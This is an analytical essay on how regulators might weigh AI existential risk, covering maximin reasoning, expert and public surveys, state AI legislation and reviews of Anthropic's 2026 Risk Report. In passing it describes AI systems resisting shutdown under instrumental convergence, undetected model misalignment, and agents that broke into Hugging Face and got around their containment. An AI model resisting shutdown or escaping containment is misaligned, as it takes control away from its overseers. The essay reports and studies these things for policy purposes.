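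*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, helps explain the spread. The experts fell into two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Many seem to have judged the danger without encountering one of the main arguments for it.

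### The trouble with maximin

The standard objection to maximin is that it can forbid almost anything. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying there, and because the plane might crash, maximin requires staying in New York.

Maximin can also forbid regulation. Suppose strict rules delayed an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic, or left one government in sole control of powerful AI, which it used to rule permanently. The worst outcome of regulating might then also be −10,000, and the two options in the example would tie under maximin. The second scenario is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power.

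The usual answer is to restrict maximin to cases where nobody can assign the odds, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and the burden of avoiding it is bearable. Harsanyi's traveler fails the first condition because airlines have good accident statistics. Arbel and colleagues add that the danger must be plausible and more than trivial, which excludes alien invasions. These limits are sensible, but they still depend on judgments about probability. Someone has to decide that extinction by AI is plausible and that an AI tyranny caused by regulation is not, and people who disagree about *p* will also disagree about which dangers are plausible.

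They have four more answers for critics who say that caution would cost too much:

- Many of AI's benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation need not mean a ban.
- Avoiding extinction can be worth giving up even huge gains, since human life is already very valuable and people will go on innovating without superhuman AI.
- A government could relax the rules in an emergency, for example if an asteroid were approaching.
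- There is a moral duty to choose the safer path, partly because later generations can always decide to speed up.

The last of these seems the strongest, because extinction, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. The emergency argument is weaker, because a government that relaxed its rules when it spotted the asteroid might find that nobody had built the AI it needed. Arbel and colleagues correctly reply that this possibility cannot justify having no regulation at all, but it is still a drawback of strict rules.

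### Is the research any good?

Some critics think regulators should not weigh this danger at all, because the research behind it is poor. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech reviewed the literature on existential risk for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Mueller considers it an illusion that distracts governments from real problems. In his view, writers on the subject attribute human motives such as self-preservation to machines, and assume that superior calculation would bring almost unlimited power.

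Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, according to *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary from Bareis's research institute, Human-IST.

These reviews are a good reason not to treat the number of papers on extinction as evidence that extinction is likely. But weak arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is small. Mueller's point about motives also needs care, because the researchers he criticizes mostly don't claim that machines want to live. They argue that a system with almost any goal would achieve less of it if switched off, so it might resist shutdown without fearing death.

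In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence to support the charge that talk of extinction had drawn money and attention away from present harms. They found no evidence that it had caused the boom in AI investment, for which the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the point about causation is fair.

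### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Regulators now have some evidence about particular models as well as forecasts for the century. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of the company's own systems, calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. If they did, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its defenses would prevent catastrophic harm.

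Terms like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis. If a model is "very unlikely" to be misaligned, meaning 2%, and the defenses are "somewhat likely" to work, meaning 60%, the chance that the model is misaligned and the defenses fail is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%. In the worked example, a regulator might act on 0.8% but not on 0.04%. Both figures are upper limits on the chance of a catastrophe, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic.

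Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the research group METR, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

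This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones, because safety that depends on limited capabilities disappears as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

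Judgments about urgency can go out of date just as fast. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) accepted that the danger was real but advised governments to concentrate on more urgent problems. One reason it gave was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, but this was no longer true by the following autumn.

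Outsiders also cannot check much of the new evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, saying that disclosing it could help competitors. A regulator with a legal right to see that material would probably learn more from it than from another survey of experts.

### Preparing before deciding

Governments have options between full regulation and doing nothing. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, recommends building the capacity to respond to many possible futures while keeping options open. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor steps that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

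The worked example can show why this appeals to people who disagree about the odds. Suppose preparation costs 2, so that society gets 98 if AI is benign. If AI is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that officials notice in time to regulate and lose only 10. Otherwise they lose the full 10,000. The average outcome in the dangerous case is then

90% × (−10) + 10% × (−10,000) = −1,009

Preparing has the highest expected value if *p* is between about 0.02% and 1.8%. Leaving AI alone is better below that range, and regulating at once is better above it. Preparing is therefore the best choice at the median experienced forecaster's estimate of 0.38%, while regulating at once is best at the median AI expert's estimate of 3%. Maximin would reject preparing, because the worst outcome after preparing is still −10,000.

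Writers disagree about how long regulators should wait for evidence before acting. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but argues that it needs a stronger justification when harm is only anticipated. They think that keeping dangerous capabilities out of general use would delay their spread by a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that demands for more evidence have often served to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. It proposes making companies and governments look for the evidence.

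The value of preparing depends on the 90% chance of noticing in time. If that chance fell to 50%, the average loss in the dangerous case would be about 5,000, and regulating at once would be the best choice if *p* exceeded roughly 0.4%. OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that 90% may be optimistic.

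## What officials, experts and the public rank first

Surveys about the dangers of AI produce different rankings. Most local officials in the United States expect more surveillance. AI experts worry most about weapons and cyberattacks, and ordinary Americans respond most strongly to warnings about jobs. Part of the difference arises because researchers asked each group different questions.

| Who answered | When | Sample | What they were asked | Leading answer |
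|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | Which AI laws they would support | Privacy (64%) |
| Local US officials | Spring 2022 and spring 2023 | 524, then 504 | What AI will do between 2025 and 2050 | More surveillance (83%) |
| AI experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| US public | October 2025 | 1,063 | Which messages about AI are most and least compelling | Jobs |

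None of these studies surveyed lawyers or judges as a group. Surveys of the legal profession usually cover how lawyers use AI in their own work, not how they rank its risks. Lawyers' and judges' priorities have to be inferred from the cases they bring and decide.

### American officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials in counties, cities and townships. Of these officials, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% weaker data security and 53% threats to American democracy. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy rules, with 80% in favor. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

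These answers are now dated, and opinion was already changing quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

State legislators have more power over AI law, but the evidence about them is thinner. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and got answers from 129, in 44 states. California and Texas were among the six states with no answers. The most popular idea after privacy, supported by 45%, was to make companies assess the risks of certain AI products.

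The parties agreed on some uses of AI and split sharply on others. The table shows the share of each party that thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Personalized recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the percentages are rough, but the gaps between the parties on policing and weapons are too wide to be due to chance. These gaps may help explain why the United States has so few laws against authoritarian use of AI. Local officials of both parties had broadly similar expectations about AI's harms, but those who expect more surveillance don't necessarily object to it, and most Republican legislators did not think AI in policing was too risky.

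### From a concern to a law

Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through three state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. A bill's chances of winning votes from both parties depended heavily on how its sponsors described the problem and who testified.

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill about software that helps decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original text required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for openness instead. The bill passed unanimously. One of its main promoters was the trade group for bail insurers, whose members stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail.

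In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI and discrimination in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, over the opposition of ten insurance associations. A year later it restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools, with some Republican support. Six academics had backed that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A list of enacted laws is therefore not a ranking of dangers, because some laws exist only because an established industry wanted them or their opponents had not yet learned to lobby.

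State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14 of them, according to Hatz and colleagues. In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 measures, the National Conference of State Legislatures reports. Many dealt with narrow, present-day problems. For example, North Dakota extended its stalking law to AI-powered robots, and Arkansas clarified who owns content that AI generates. Only California and New York passed laws that year aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from frontier models, though Illinois has since done so too.

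Congress has enacted much less. Its best-known AI law of 2025, the Take It Down Act, deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Catastrophic risk therefore accounts for a small share of American AI laws, although a simple count gives North Dakota's law on stalking with robots the same weight as California's SB 53.

### What experts fear most

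*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from several countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study used 24 categories from the risk repository built by Slattery and colleagues.

When the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization and 22.1% disinformation. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm whether or not anyone intended it. If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average, so the leading choice got only about twice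 the share expected by chance.

The experts also rated how severe the harm from risks in their own fields would be by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They rated these five risks the most severe.

| Risk | Average severity if nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
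|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These numbers are alarming, but they cover several kinds of catastrophe, not only mass death. A risk counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or severely damaged democracy or privacy across a whole civilization. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold. At the $13 million per life that American agencies use, 1 million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times that threshold.

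The percentages also can't be combined in a simple way. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 = about 85%

But they are probably not independent, because one cyberattack could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. Specialists may also overrate the dangers they study.

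Neither privacy nor ordinary system failures made the top five on either list. The harms that courts and regulators handle best are therefore not the ones that experts worry about most. Experts may worry less about a danger because the law already deals with it reasonably well, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in the law.

The experts did agree that governments and the developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that responsibility and vulnerability also fall on different groups in aviation and medicines, where mandatory standards and liability push the responsible parties to protect everyone else. They consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI.

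### What worries the public

When pollsters ask about AI's dangers one at a time, people worry about most of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also cites polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently.

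On that evidence, the public worries about loss of control roughly as much as about jobs. But when asked to rank society's problems in general, people in the five countries put AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages about AI's dangers on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four short messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The messages were drawn at random from a pool of 18, with three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Mental health and inequality did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

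Three messages are a small sample for any theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so better writing might also have raised the average for existential risk. The test also measured which messages people found compelling, and few of those people may ever sign a petition or call a legislator. Still, the result is awkward for campaigners who have made extinction their central message.

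### The argument that extinction is a distraction

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected in an essay for Undark that the warning would suit the AI industry and harm everyone else.

Calo gave two reasons. The first is that discussing a hypothetical danger costs a company much less than fixing the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses that its products already cause. The second is that warnings about extinction make the technology look immensely powerful, and "doomsaying is great marketing". Calo accepted that society could in theory deal with both kinds of harm, but said that in practice "money and attention are finite".

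A month later, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a similar case. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete over AI, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objected that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

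*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also criticizes both sides of the debate for paying too little attention to poorer countries, where misinformation had done damage even before modern chatbots.

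Wimbish and Dayen (2026) updated the argument that September in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. After Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", they thought the resulting "mass panic" was a terrible setting for making policy. They suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want to slow down because of how much money the companies were spending, not because of safety. They were especially suspicious of proposals to let the largest companies coordinate their pace, which they called "cartelization", and preferred to use existing laws.

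Competitors who agree to slow down may also agree to charge more, so an antitrust lawyer should examine any such deal closely. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that existing laws can apply to new kinds of AI accident.

Other parts of Calo's argument have held up poorly. Calo expected action on extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. It has since included binding laws in three states and bills in Congress that would let the government block a model. Calo also saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to one that could get around every effort to contain it. Agents did get around their containment in the Hugging Face breach, though the breach fell well short of what Calo described.

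The two versions of the argument are also difficult to reconcile. Companies were supposedly talking about extinction to attract investment in 2023 and to excuse a slowdown in 2026. Both could be true at different times, but a theory that can explain whatever the companies do is hard to test.

### The replies

Arbel and colleagues reply that concern about present harms and concern about future ones support each other, and they link both to the alignment problem. Suppose a company wants a hiring program to find good workers, but the program learns to copy the prejudices of past managers. The program isn't doing what the company wanted, and the same kind of failure would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, Brauner and Chan similarly argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

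This is right about testing before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would help with both kinds of harm. It is less convincing about other remedies. Preventing the theft of a frontier model does nothing for an applicant whom a hiring program has unfairly rejected, and retraining people who lose their jobs does not help keep a model under control. A regulator with a fixed budget would still have to choose between such remedies.

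In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticizes the editorial, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares the editors to the NASA officials who scorned engineers' advice to delay the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a journal without comparable expertise should not have dismissed the fears of leading AI scientists as "fearmongering".

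Price makes a good case against ignoring the danger, but his principle does not settle how much money or time it should get, which was Calo's question. Price acknowledges that resources are limited and recommends that the same people work on both short-term and long-term risks, which would at least reduce duplication.

### Do warnings about extinction change what people worry about?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the argument with three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then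 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should care less about immediate harms than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
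|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that third experiment also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and immediate harm more likely.

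This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, though it can't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage. The ratings also let people worry about everything at once, since someone who gave extinction an 8 could still give misinformation any score. The message test forced a choice, and extinction ranked below jobs, so fear of extinction does not seem to be crowding out everyday concerns among the public.

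### Legislators' time, money and lobbying

Calo's argument was about institutions as well as public opinion. A committee that spends a day on extinction has one less day for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review from September, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. The evidence on these effects is piecemeal and mixed.

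California's record counts against the argument. In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and two weeks later he signed one on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Concern about catastrophes evidently did not stop the legislature from addressing a harm that was already happening.

Some official bodies, however, have narrowed their work. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped privacy in 2026. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both decisions moved expert attention away from harms that people already suffer, though neither was necessarily about extinction, and the British one was mainly about national security.

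The European Union's priorities are less clear. It is enforcing its rules on general-purpose models but has postponed those on hiring, credit and policing. The EU gave practical reasons for the delay, and the same amending law banned AI for making sexual images without consent, so the delay is not clear evidence that the EU has been distracted from current harms.

Political spending by the AI industry is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction serves AI companies. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favor light regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on catastrophic AI risk. The fund's backers would probably not oppose such a legislator if they thought fear of catastrophe was good for business.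 But some AI companies could still gain from strict rules if they expect to meet them more easily than their rivals.

Stories about present harm may also build more public support for regulation than warnings of extinction do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Search data is volatile, and a few weeks of interest don't show that people will press for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously but, reversing Calo's argument, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They hope the resulting audits, safety tests and liability rules will also protect against catastrophe, though they admit that legislators might stop at much smaller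 measures, such as age limits for chatbots.
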